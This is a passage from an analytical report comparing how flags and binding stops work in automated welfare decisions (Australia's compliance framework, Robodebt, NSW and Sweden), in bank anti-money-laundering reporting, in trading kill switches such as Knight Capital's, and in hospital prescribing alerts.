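A better argument for caution is that an official who halts a programme on mere suspicion may herself be breaking the law. At a Senate hearing in February 2025, James declined to suspend the whole framework, saying "I can't not make decisions that the Act requires me to make", as quoted in *Govt’s employment tech raises legal doubts*. This objection is serious where the law uses "must", but much weaker for the cancellations, because the word that made them unlawful, "may", also meant that nobody was obliged to cancel. Refusing ever to use a discretion could arguably be unlawful too, but pausing for a few months to get advice is different. About a week after the hearing, James paused two more kinds of penalty.

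Faults in the software itself lasted longer. DEWR's IT staff found an error in April 2020 that kept people in the final penalty stage for too long, and a second error in June 2021. DEWR released the fixes in August and September 2023, more than three years after finding the first error. The two errors affected 1,165 people. The fixes caused a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that DEWR has repaid more than A$1.2 million because of these bugs.

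It is not known how often complaints changed anything. People lodged 11,652 complaints about the employment service between July 2022 and July 2024, 94% of them about providers. DEWR could not tell the Commonwealth Ombudsman the outcomes of the complaints about providers, because it only began recording outcomes in March 2025.

### Why 45 more people lost their payments

The order of 4 July 2024 paused only cancellations under section 42AF(2) of the social security law. The software kept cancelling payments under section 42AM, which applies to people who miss a task and then don't "reconnect", usually by contacting their provider, within four weeks. Another 45 people lost their payments this way before James paused those cancellations too, on 24 September.

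The July order didn't protect these 45 people because it did not cover cancellations under section 42AM, where the Commonwealth Ombudsman places all of theirs. The software therefore did not breach the order. The cancellations were probably wrong because of a separate IT fault. The computer counted the four weeks from when it notified people of the missed task, instead of from when it notified them that they had to reconnect, so the period ended two days early. DEWR says that the fault began in December 2020 and that it found out in September 2024. The Ombudsman found only that the 45 should not have lost their payments, so the link between the fault and each case is an inference.

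If the order was meant to stop decisions under section 42AF(2), there was no known leakage, but if it was meant to stop unlawful automatic cancellations, 45 got through in 82 days. Those 45 may be a small part of the problem. The second report mentions concerns about other cancellations under section 42AM and cites a newspaper analysis that found more than 300,000 illegal cancellations.

DEWR found the date fault and paused the cancellations within the same month, much faster than it had responded to the missing discretion. It was already examining the system by then, and a miscounted date is easier to recognise than a misread statute because checking a 28-day count doesn't require a legal opinion.

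In February 2025, despite the July 2024 pause, Services Australia was still sending job seekers letters warning that their next failure could cancel their payment. Anyone who believed the letters would have felt the same pressure as before. DEWR's guidelines for providers didn't mention the pause until June 2025. DEWR was still running the pause manually in late 2025, so it presumably depended on staff to keep intervening.

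The Ombudsman's office and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) learned of the pause on 27 November 2024, almost five months after the order, when DEWR briefed them, according to ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024). An earlier announcement could have helped people who had already lost money to gather evidence while they still remembered the details.

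### Compensation and restart

DEWR first wrote to the affected job seekers in June 2025, 11 months after the pause. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion properly.

| Group | People | Recommended for compensation by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DEWR's records were enough at first review | 603 | 603 |
| Asked for more information and replied | 54 | 37 |
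| Asked for more information, then accepted after DEWR checked its records again | 11 | 11 |
| Everyone else | 296 | 0 |
| Total | 964 | 651 |

DEWR asked 361 people for more information. Only 54 replied, but more than two-thirds of them were successful. If the other 307 had equally good cases, about 200 of them would have qualified. The true number is probably lower, since people with strong evidence had more reason to reply. But not replying is weak evidence that someone lost nothing, because DEWR asked people, some of them homeless or seriously ill, to document events from up to three years before.

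DEWR reasons that its compensation scheme pays for actual loss, and that the error caused no loss to a person whose benefit an officer would have cancelled anyway. The Commonwealth Ombudsman answers that all 964 people lost their payments unlawfully, through no fault of their own, and that the burden of proof should not fall on them. The Ombudsman's argument is stronger, because no officer ever used the discretion and nobody can now reliably say what one would have decided. At the average payment so far, compensating the remaining 313 people would cost about A$450,000.

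In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), James promised not to resume cancellations until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful. This reversed the burden of proof, because before July 2024 DEWR would stop cancellations only if someone showed they were unlawful. The new standard was hard to meet, since the consultancy Deloitte had just concluded in a review that it couldn't vouch for the software's decisions.

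Two parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks. DEWR says it first removed every recorded failure and lifted every active suspension, so nobody re-entered the system with a penalty history that the old software might have got wrong. It corrected the date calculation and now requires providers' staff to complete training before they can use the compliance functions. People now have five business days to give a reason or re-engage before a suspension takes effect.

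The cancellations that James paused in July 2024 were still on hold after that restart, along with three other kinds of penalty. Her successor, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that these were more complex to return to lawful administration, Shepparton News reports. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) says the government has set aside A$44 million for the repairs, largely to pay for human decision-makers. That is nearly 50 times what the affected job seekers had received by December 2025. The expense of putting real decisions back into an automated process may help explain the reluctance to find out that the law required them.

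### Robodebt

Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme, was a much larger failure of this kind. It claimed debts from welfare recipients by spreading their annual income evenly across the year, although their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight. Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that this might not be lawful. In August 2018 a law firm advised that it wasn't, but officials left that advice in draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019.

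The Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, it blamed the removal of "the human element" for much of the harm and described a project in which officials suppressed concerns. Two months later, outside lawyers told DEWR about the unlawful cancellations, and the department again held draft advice for months while the decisions continued. Lawyers normally send a draft first, but an agency could have a rule that if the draft finds the agency probably lacks the power to make a class of decisions, it pauses those decisions until the final version arrives.

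The Royal Commission's report led to the delay of one safeguard. The 2022 law required DEWR's Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on matters such as natural justice, bias and privacy in online employment services. DEWR had a draft, but after the Royal Commission James deferred the framework to make it consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. There was still no framework in August 2025. The Ombudsman pointed out that James could have made one and revised it later.

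### A human sign-off in New South Wales

Adding a person to an automated process doesn't necessarily make it lawful, as New South Wales found with its garnishee orders. These orders let Revenue NSW take unpaid fines and other debts directly from people's bank accounts. Automation made them very easy to issue, and the agency went from sending 6,905 in 2010–11 to 1,517,748 in 2017–18.

IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards* summarises the state ombudsman's findings. From January 2016 to March 2019, the software issued orders without any authorised official making the judgement the law required. Revenue NSW then added a human review step, but the system remained defective for another three years. Officials had no clear and complete basis for their decisions, and the software didn't fully record how they reached those decisions.

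The new step passed the waiting test if each order waited for an official's sign-off. But at the 2017–18 volume, spending one minute on each order would have occupied about 14 people full time, and a minute is not long to judge whether someone can afford to lose the money in her account. Careful review would have required far more staff or far fewer orders.

Other changes probably protected people better. Revenue NSW began leaving a minimum amount in every account, which helps even people who never object. It also built a model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them from the automated process. The state's Solicitor General has advised that the version in use for fines since May 2022 is lawful.

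### A Swedish model withdrawn during an inspection

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, introduced a machine learning model in 2013 that scored benefit applicants for fraud risk. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. In November 2024 the news organisations Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. Amnesty International called for the agency to stop using it immediately. The agency replied that the system fully complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to benefits would get them whether or not the model had flagged them.

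The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, began an inspection in June 2025, and the welfare agency withdrew the model before the inspection ended. IMY closed the case in November because the system was no longer in use and any risks had ceased, as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports. The agency therefore stopped using the model between seven and twelve months after the criticism was published.

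The agency gave a reason other than the inspection for stopping the model. It said it had done so to assess whether the model complied with the EU AI Act, whose main duties for benefit systems did not yet apply. It also had no plans to bring the model back, because it now received data on absences directly from employers. Having a replacement makes it much easier to stop using a system, so the agency may have been ready to give up the model even without the inspection.

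The voluntary withdrawal protected future applicants, but it also ended the inquiry. People the model had already selected for investigation therefore got no ruling on whether they had been treated lawfully. IMY could have completed the inspection, but that would have taken resources from work on systems still in use. An agency that expects a bad ruling has an obvious incentive to withdraw a system first, which stops the system sooner but hurts anyone seeking compensation.

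### What brings about a halt

The intervals differ widely, even within one department:

| System and fault | First known flag | Halt or repair | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework, missing discretion | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | July 2024 | Almost 10 months, or over 3 years from Services Australia's question |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, penalty stage too long | IT staff, April 2020 | August–September 2023 | Over 3 years |
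| Targeted Compliance Framework, miscounted dates | DEWR, September 2024 | September 2024 | Less than a month |
| Robodebt, income averaging | Government lawyers, late 2014 | November 2019 | Almost 5 years |
| Swedish fraud-risk model, biased selection | Journalists, November 2024 | June–November 2025 | 7–12 months |

Most of these flags came from people who could see the law, the software or many cases at once. This pattern fits the idea that lawyers and auditors should be able to put a whole class of decisions on hold. It is also partly a result of how such cases become known, because investigators reconstruct warnings from memos and emails, and a claimant's phone call rarely leaves as clear a record.

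In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues examined a larger collection of 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled. Such a collection can show what preceded a cancellation, such as a court case, press criticism or disappointing results, but not which of these made cancellation more likely, because it leaves out systems that faced the same problems and kept running.

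The 61 cancelled systems can't show on their own whether press criticism made cancellation more likely, because that also depends on how many of the surviving systems were criticised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that journalists had criticised 30 of the 61, and that governments had 600 comparable systems in all. If journalists had criticised 300 of the 600, governments would have cancelled about 10% of both the criticised systems and the others, suggesting that criticism made no difference. If journalists had criticised only 60, governments would have cancelled half of the criticised systems and about 6% of the others, suggesting that criticism had a large effect.

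A study of cancelled systems can miss problems found in systems that were not cancelled. In February 2024, the British welfare department assessed a model that helped select benefit claims for fraud checks and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The study would include that finding only if the department cancelled the model. The Targeted Compliance Framework doesn't fit neatly into such a study either, because DEWR has paused parts of it, repaired it and partly restarted it. The study also can't give the share of flags that were acted on, because nobody has counted the flags that led to no action.

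A study could answer the question by starting from a list of operating systems, following all of them for several years, and recording the date of every flag and what the agency did next. Few governments publish such a list. DEWR's case suggests that the dates would also be hard to get, since it took an ombudsman with legal powers to establish when the department first knew.

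## Evidence from banks and trading firms

Finance has better figures on flags than benefit agencies do, because banks have to report suspicious customers to the government, which counts the reports. Finance also uses both flags and binding stops. An American bank that suspects a payment involves crime files a report and may make the payment anyway. A British bank can ask the authorities for consent before making such a payment, and then has to wait for an answer. If the money belongs to someone on a sanctions list, the bank has to freeze it.

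### Report, ask or freeze

Suppose a customer of an American bank deposits $9,000 in cash six days in a row, perhaps to stay under the $10,000 limit above which banks automatically report cash. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert, and an investigator looks at the account. If she finds the deposits suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects them. Treasury rules give the bank 30 days to file from when it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must also phone the police at once if the matter is urgent, such as an ongoing laundering scheme. None of these steps stops a payment, so the report is a logged objection rather than a binding stop. The bank may refuse the next payment or close the account, but the reporting rules require neither.

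In Britain, a bank that moves money it suspects is criminal risks prosecution under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 unless it first requests a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. The agency has seven working days to reply. If it consents or doesn't reply in that time, the bank may pay. Consent protects the bank from prosecution but doesn't certify that the money is clean. If the agency refuses, the bank has to wait another 31 days while investigators decide whether to seek a court order freezing the money. A court can extend that wait by up to 186 days, in steps of at most 31, so a hold can last more than seven months. A bank that pays without consent has no defence if it turns out to have laundered money, as Neopay's *UKFIU Annual Report shows Denied DAML Requests up 59%* warns payment firms.

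Banks don't have to ask about small sums when they run a customer's account. The limit rose from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023 and to £3,000 in July 2025, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Exempting small sums is sensible because holding a small payment prevents little harm but can leave someone unable to buy food.

Banks have the least choice when sanctions apply. Under US rules, a bank that finds a listed person's money must freeze it, normally in an interest-bearing account, and tell the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control within 10 business days. The money stays frozen, with no time limit, until the office licenses a payment or takes the person off the list. This strict default is suitable because the government has already decided who may not be paid, and the bank only has to work out whether its customer is that person.

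### What British consent requests lead to

According to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*, banks and other firms sent the agency 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, of which 57,666 (6.7%) asked for consent. The other 93% only logged objections, much like the American reports, so the British system still consists mostly of records even though Britain has added a hold.

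The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports that the requests led to 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints, which kept £382.6 million from suspected criminals. The sum was a record and 59% more than the year before, but a single request accounted for more than £103 million of it. Without that request, the rise would have been about 16%. Neopay's headline wrongly applies the 59% rise to the number of refusals instead of the amount of money.

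The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* gives a fuller account of what happened to requests in the previous year:

| Outcome, April 2023 to March 2024 | Requests | Share of 57,081 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, then a freezing order or similar action | 1,797 | 3.1% |
| Refused, then granted | 906 | 1.6% |
| Refused, with neither of those results | 178 | 0.3% |
| Expressly granted | 10,419 | 18.3% |
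| Neither refused nor expressly granted | 43,781 | 76.7% |

The last row presumably includes requests that the agency left unanswered until the notice period ended. If so, many holds ended because time ran out, not because anyone had judged the payment harmless.

Counting only refusals gives an action rate of 5%, but this misses some useful flags. About £50 million of the £240 million denied that year came from requests the agency had granted, so investigators sometimes let a payment go through and took the money later. The rate may also include some refusals unrelated to crime. Clifford Chance's *NCA Annual Report Highlights Key SAR and DAML Trends for 2023-2024* (2025) notes that the agency doesn't clearly define a refusal, and assumes that the count includes requests with too little information.

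The best evidence that the hold has an effect is from 1,804 refusals in cases where the agency knew of no earlier investigation. Investigators went on to freeze or take a total of £121 million in 976 of them. A report without a hold might also have led them to some of that money, but the customer would have had longer to move it.

In 2024–25, there was about one freezing order or similar action for every 28 requests, or 3.6%. At that rate, holds are justified if stopping a criminal payment does at least 27 times as much good as a needless hold does harm. The average hold lasted 2.8 days before a decision, so that ratio seems achievable for most payments. The average sum per order, £187,000, makes the case for holds look stronger than it is because a few very large cases raise it. In 2023–24, 1,743 of the 1,797 refused requests that led to action involved less than £500,000 each, and the average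 among those 1,743 was about £52,000.

### How many American reports anyone uses

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The total is a poor guide to an ordinary bank, because the ten biggest filers sent 48% of the reports in fiscal 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024). FinCEN doesn't publish the share of reports that led anyone to act. It publishes figures on how many investigations involved reports, which makes the reports look much more useful.

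In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had at least one bank report of any kind about the main subject. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report, or 10.4% of all investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of these reporting rules, estimates that the IRS carried out 2,631 investigations that year. On that estimate, about 275 began with a suspicious activity report, or about one for every 17,000 filed.

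That last ratio understates how much the reports are used, because the IRS is only one of 464 agencies that can search them. The FBI's figures are a little broader. About 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% if none is counted twice, named someone under investigation in five FBI programmes. The FBI also arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank reports, but those reports may not have come first or helped, since a bank may well file a report on a customer because it received a subpoena about him.

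There is a count of how many currency transaction reports have been opened. Banks file these reports automatically when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the number filed from fiscal 2014 to 2023 at about 167 million. Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) notes that police and other agencies looked at about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal.

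The 5.4% figure understates use because federal agencies also search copies of the data in their own systems, which handled 96% of all searches by fiscal 2025. But agencies can open a report without acting on it. Suspicious activity reports are probably opened more often, since a person at the bank has already judged them worth sending, but the 5.4% figure doesn't show how much more often.

Better numbers are missing because law enforcement agencies mostly don't record whether a report was useful, GAO found in 2022, according to the trade site MeriTalk. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which of their reports helped, and banks can't use that information to improve their flags. In a FinCEN survey of its users, 91% of about 1,400 respondents said the data was valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what this shows. A rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would not address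 the lack of feedback, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

Britain has more data on its consent requests than on ordinary reports, partly because consent requests put payments on hold. A bank with a frozen payment needs an answer, and each answer creates a record of the date and result, while nobody has to answer an ordinary report.

The US has one programme that tries to stop the transfer of stolen money. If a victim of online fraud reports the theft quickly, FinCEN can ask its counterparts abroad to freeze the funds. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals covering $362.6 million. Its partners froze half of that sum, and $95.5 million went back to victims. These flags were unusually good because the victim could identify the fraudulent payment. The result can't be extended to 4.8 million reports, most of which are about customers who have made no complaint.

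### The FinCEN Files

In September 2020, BuzzFeed News, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and more than 100 other news organisations published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports. The reports covered about $2 trillion in payments between 1999 and 2017. They showed that large banks kept moving money for customers they had already reported.

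HSBC filed its first report on an investment scheme called WCM777 in October 2013. The BBC found that the scheme's Hong Kong accounts stayed open until the following spring, by which time US regulators had brought fraud charges and the accounts were empty.

The banks replied that they had met their duty to report, and that the law forbids them to discuss reports or tip off customers. Several added that the payments were old and that they had since improved their controls. The banks are right about the law, which also explains why a bank might hesitate to refuse a payment, since an unexplained refusal could warn a launderer. The police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so that they can follow the money, and the leaked reports don't show when that happened.

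The secrecy rule only restricts what a bank may say, so it doesn't require the bank to make the next payment. In most cases, the law let banks choose whether to keep serving these customers, and those that did kept earning fees.

The leak can't show how often this happens, because it contained less than 0.02% of the reports that banks filed between 2011 and 2017, and officials had gathered many of them for particular investigations. The $2 trillion is the value of payments that banks found suspicious, not of proven crime. Within days, GAO published its own finding that police agencies underused the reports. BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were At The Heart Of The FinCEN Files* covers that finding alongside the investigation. Together, they suggest that banks considered their job done once they had filed a report, and that agencies often didn't act on it.

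### Millions of alerts, and the payments that never raised one

Most flags in a bank never reach the government. According to a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, 19 US institutions reviewed about 16 million monitoring alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 reports for every 100 alerts. At the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to follow-up from law enforcement.

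People in the industry tend to call the other 96 alerts false positives, but some may not be, because an investigator may wrongly close an alert about a real launderer and several alerts may go into one report. The lobby group also wants lighter rules, so it benefits from low numbers. Even so, holding a payment for every alert would clearly be a mistake. At the invented agency's threshold of 4.8%, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if every report filed were right. It would be much better to have a person review the alerts first, then hold payments and ask for consent only for those that remain.

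Banks also have a reason to file weak reports, because regulators punish them for missing a launderer but rarely for reporting an innocent customer. Clifford Chance expected more of these defensive reports after the Court of Appeal confirmed in June 2024 that British law defines criminal property broadly. Reporting is also expensive, and made up 28% of the cost of complying with US money-laundering rules at 11 institutions GAO studied, according to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020).

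A bank can reduce its alerts by monitoring less, and this is roughly what happened at TD Bank. In October 2024 the Canadian bank's US business pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. According to the Justice Department, the bank's software had left 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored since January 2018. Executives had insisted on keeping budgets flat from year to year.

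Staff noticed the suspicious transactions anyway. One employee saw that a group of customers had bought more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in a single day, and asked how that wasn't money laundering. "oh it 100% is", a back-office colleague replied. A branch manager told his superiors that tellers no longer felt comfortable handling transactions for the group, which moved more than $470 million through the bank in total.

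A teller's objection at TD was evidently not enough to hold the next deposit. The usual statistics would not have shown this, because neither a payment that the software skips nor a remark between colleagues counts as an alert. To find out whether a bank acts on its flags, a regulator should therefore also ask what share of payments the software checks, and arrange some covert test deposits at the counter.

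### What a needless hold costs the customer

The National Crime Agency refused 2,881 requests in 2023–24 and later granted 906 of them, or 31%, up from 4% the year before. This share is the nearest official figure to a wrongful-stop rate. The agency attributes most of the rise to investigators making more use of the 31 days after a refusal to look into cases properly. Some of the 906 holds may have helped an investigation in other ways, and some of the 1,797 refusals that led to action probably affected innocent people, because a freezing order needs only reasonable suspicion.

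Shorter holds affect far more customers. If every request in 2024–25 delayed one payment for the average 2.8 days, customers waited a total of about 161,000 days, or 79 days for each order that investigators obtained. Most of these delays probably did little harm. But solicitors, conveyancers and estate agents made about 1,800 of the requests, and missing the completion date on a house can cost a buyer thousands of pounds.

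The secrecy rules make a wrongful hold hard to correct. A bank can ask ordinary questions about a payment, but it may not say that a report caused the delay. The customer doesn't know what the problem is, so he can't offer the contract or payslip that would resolve it, and he has no one to phone about the mistake.

Customers usually cannot recover their losses when a bank delays a transfer on suspicion. Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, sued HSBC for more than $300 million after it delayed four transfers in 2006 and 2007, some of them while it waited for consent. He said the delays had led the Zimbabwean authorities to seize his assets. The High Court rejected the claim in 2012 because the bank's suspicion had been genuine. Since 2015, British law has also protected firms from civil liability for reports they make in good faith. This protection makes staff more willing to flag, but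 customers bear the losses when a flag is mistaken.

Sanctions checks create a different risk, because they can flag people who merely share a name with someone under sanctions. In 2011 a US car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after a credit report marked him as a possible match for someone on the Treasury's list. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. It had put similar alerts in the files of 8,185 people in the class that sued it, and had sent 1,853 of those files to businesses within seven months, according to the Supreme Court's judgment in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). Checking dates of birth would have cleared many of these people before anyone lost a sale.

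### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading software can do more damage in a minute than most payment systems do in a day, so a person who has to notice the problem and decide what to do will usually act too late. Knight Capital's staff had time to act only before the market opened, but nobody followed up on the error emails they received then.

The order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The old code on the missed server once had a counter that stopped it when the exchanges had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the old code, so when that code ran again in 2012, it had no check to stop it once an order was filled. The SEC found that 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the orders were complete,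 but it didn't send this information to the router.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Many of these trades were booked to an account with a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second and would have passed that limit within the first second. An automatic link between the limit and the router could have caught this in time, but a person watching a dashboard could not. Knight already had a similar shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

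Technicians made the fault worse when they tried to repair it. While the market was open, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers began to run the old code too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of trading. Disconnecting first would have lost Knight some business that morning, but a needless halt would have inconvenienced many customers, because Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading.

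Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Controls that block an order before it leaves

Knight broke SEC Rule 15c3-5, which was adopted in 2010 and had mostly been in force since July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, have an obviously wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a defective certificate in March 2012. The internal review behind it had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen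 if the router malfunctioned. A legal duty to have a stop is evidently not enough if the firm checks its own compliance and doesn't test the stop against a realistic fault.

The American rule doesn't mention a kill switch by name, but the EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, have required one since January 2018. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

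The same regulation contains something close to a complete binding stop. Firms must limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. Firms may send an order that their controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. Benefit agencies could copy these provisions almost word for word.

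A kill switch cancels only orders that haven't traded yet. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned everything the router had bought by then. Stopping can also leave a firm exposed if it has bought one stock but not yet sold another to balance the risk. A trading firm therefore has to decide in advance who will close such positions and how quickly.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion through a typing error. Hard limits blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest triggered only a pop-up warning. The pop-up contained 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024, partly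 because it had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

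## Evidence from hospital prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against information such as the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and raises an alert if it finds a possible problem. Hospitals have tried both messages that a doctor can dismiss and blocks that a doctor can't easily pass. The Citigroup case involved both kinds of control but only one mistaken order. Hospital software raises hundreds of thousands of alerts, so researchers can count how people respond to each kind.

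### Soft stops and hard stops

A soft stop is an alert that the doctor can override alone. A hard stop either prevents the order altogether or holds it until someone else releases it. Yale University researchers used this distinction in a 2018 review, which TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises. By their definition, an alert that requires a reason is still a soft stop, because the doctor can supply the reason herself.

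*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (2021) uses "hard stop" differently, for any alert that needs a response, which would include a box asking for a reason. The Yale definition is closer to a binding stop.

### The warfarin trial

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians still prescribed them together. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial of a stronger measure, which their team ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006.

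Half the clinicians got a pop-up that blocked the order for the second drug. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, called it a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still get the order through in two deliberately inconvenient ways. They could phone the pharmacist or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times. The other half saw no pop-up and got the usual phone call.

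The researchers counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts (or orders that would have raised one) | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The share of clinicians' responses that were repeat orders fell by half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. (Strom and Schinnar's "88% less likely" refers to the odds, adjusted for differences between clinicians.) The effect was greatest in the first three months and then shrank steadily, but the two groups still differed at the end.

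The 10-minute measure is rather crude. It counted a clinician who reordered the drug an hour later as a success. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 78 of the 83 repeat orders in the pop-up group were for warfarin. According to the pop-up, a warfarin order would be processed once the clinician stopped the antibiotic, so some of the repeat orders counted as failures may have come from clinicians following its advice.

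Each month the investigators checked whether the block had harmed patients, and they found four who had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The investigators found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, less than a month early. The board had originally doubted that the trial was ethical because it was so sure the pop-up would work that it didn't want to deprive the control group of it.

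The block delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients. Even if it had kept the other 48 from taking both drugs, it would have spared at most 12 patients the combination for each one it delayed. Whether that does more good than harm depends on how often the combination causes serious bleeding and how often a short delay causes a clot or an infection. Strom and Schinnar say that the trial did not settle this, and that doing so would require checking the records of patients who went on to take both drugs.

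The board in effect placed a binding stop on the experiment. It had prepared for this by insisting on monthly monitoring from the start, and the hospitals could safely return to the phone calls.

The design of the pop-up may have contributed to the delays. It directed clinicians with an urgent need for the antibiotic to the pharmacy, but its only advice to those ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic. Some patients, such as some with HIV, need both drugs, and Penn Medicine said about 300 patients a year received both. The block also seems to have created no task for anyone else, whereas a held case at the invented benefit agency joins a reviewer's queue. Clinicians in the trial had to seek the release themselves, so an order could lapse without anyone deciding that it should.

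### Hard stops in other hospitals

The Philadelphia trial compared a block with a phone call, so it can't show how a hard stop compares with a soft one. Four of the 32 studies of hard stops in the Yale review made that comparison. The hard stop did better in three. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, the two did equally well. None of the four compared how many patients came to harm.

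Hard stops also led some staff to work around them. In one hospital, a note template required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could continue. They avoided the template, and the purpose went unrecorded as often as before. In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Doctors often clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory records. A false entry is worse than an ordinary override because it misleads the next person who reads the record. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a safety bulletin, recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to make workarounds less likely.

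The wider research on prescribing alerts looks favourable but is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Improvements were less common in the randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the studies with weaker designs (50 of 56). Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit, such as shorter stays in intensive care.

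A hospital in Shanghai that treats eye, ear, nose and throat disorders uses three levels of alert in one system. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, counted the results for 2024, when the software flagged 123,914 prescriptions:

| Level | What the doctor has to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
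|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

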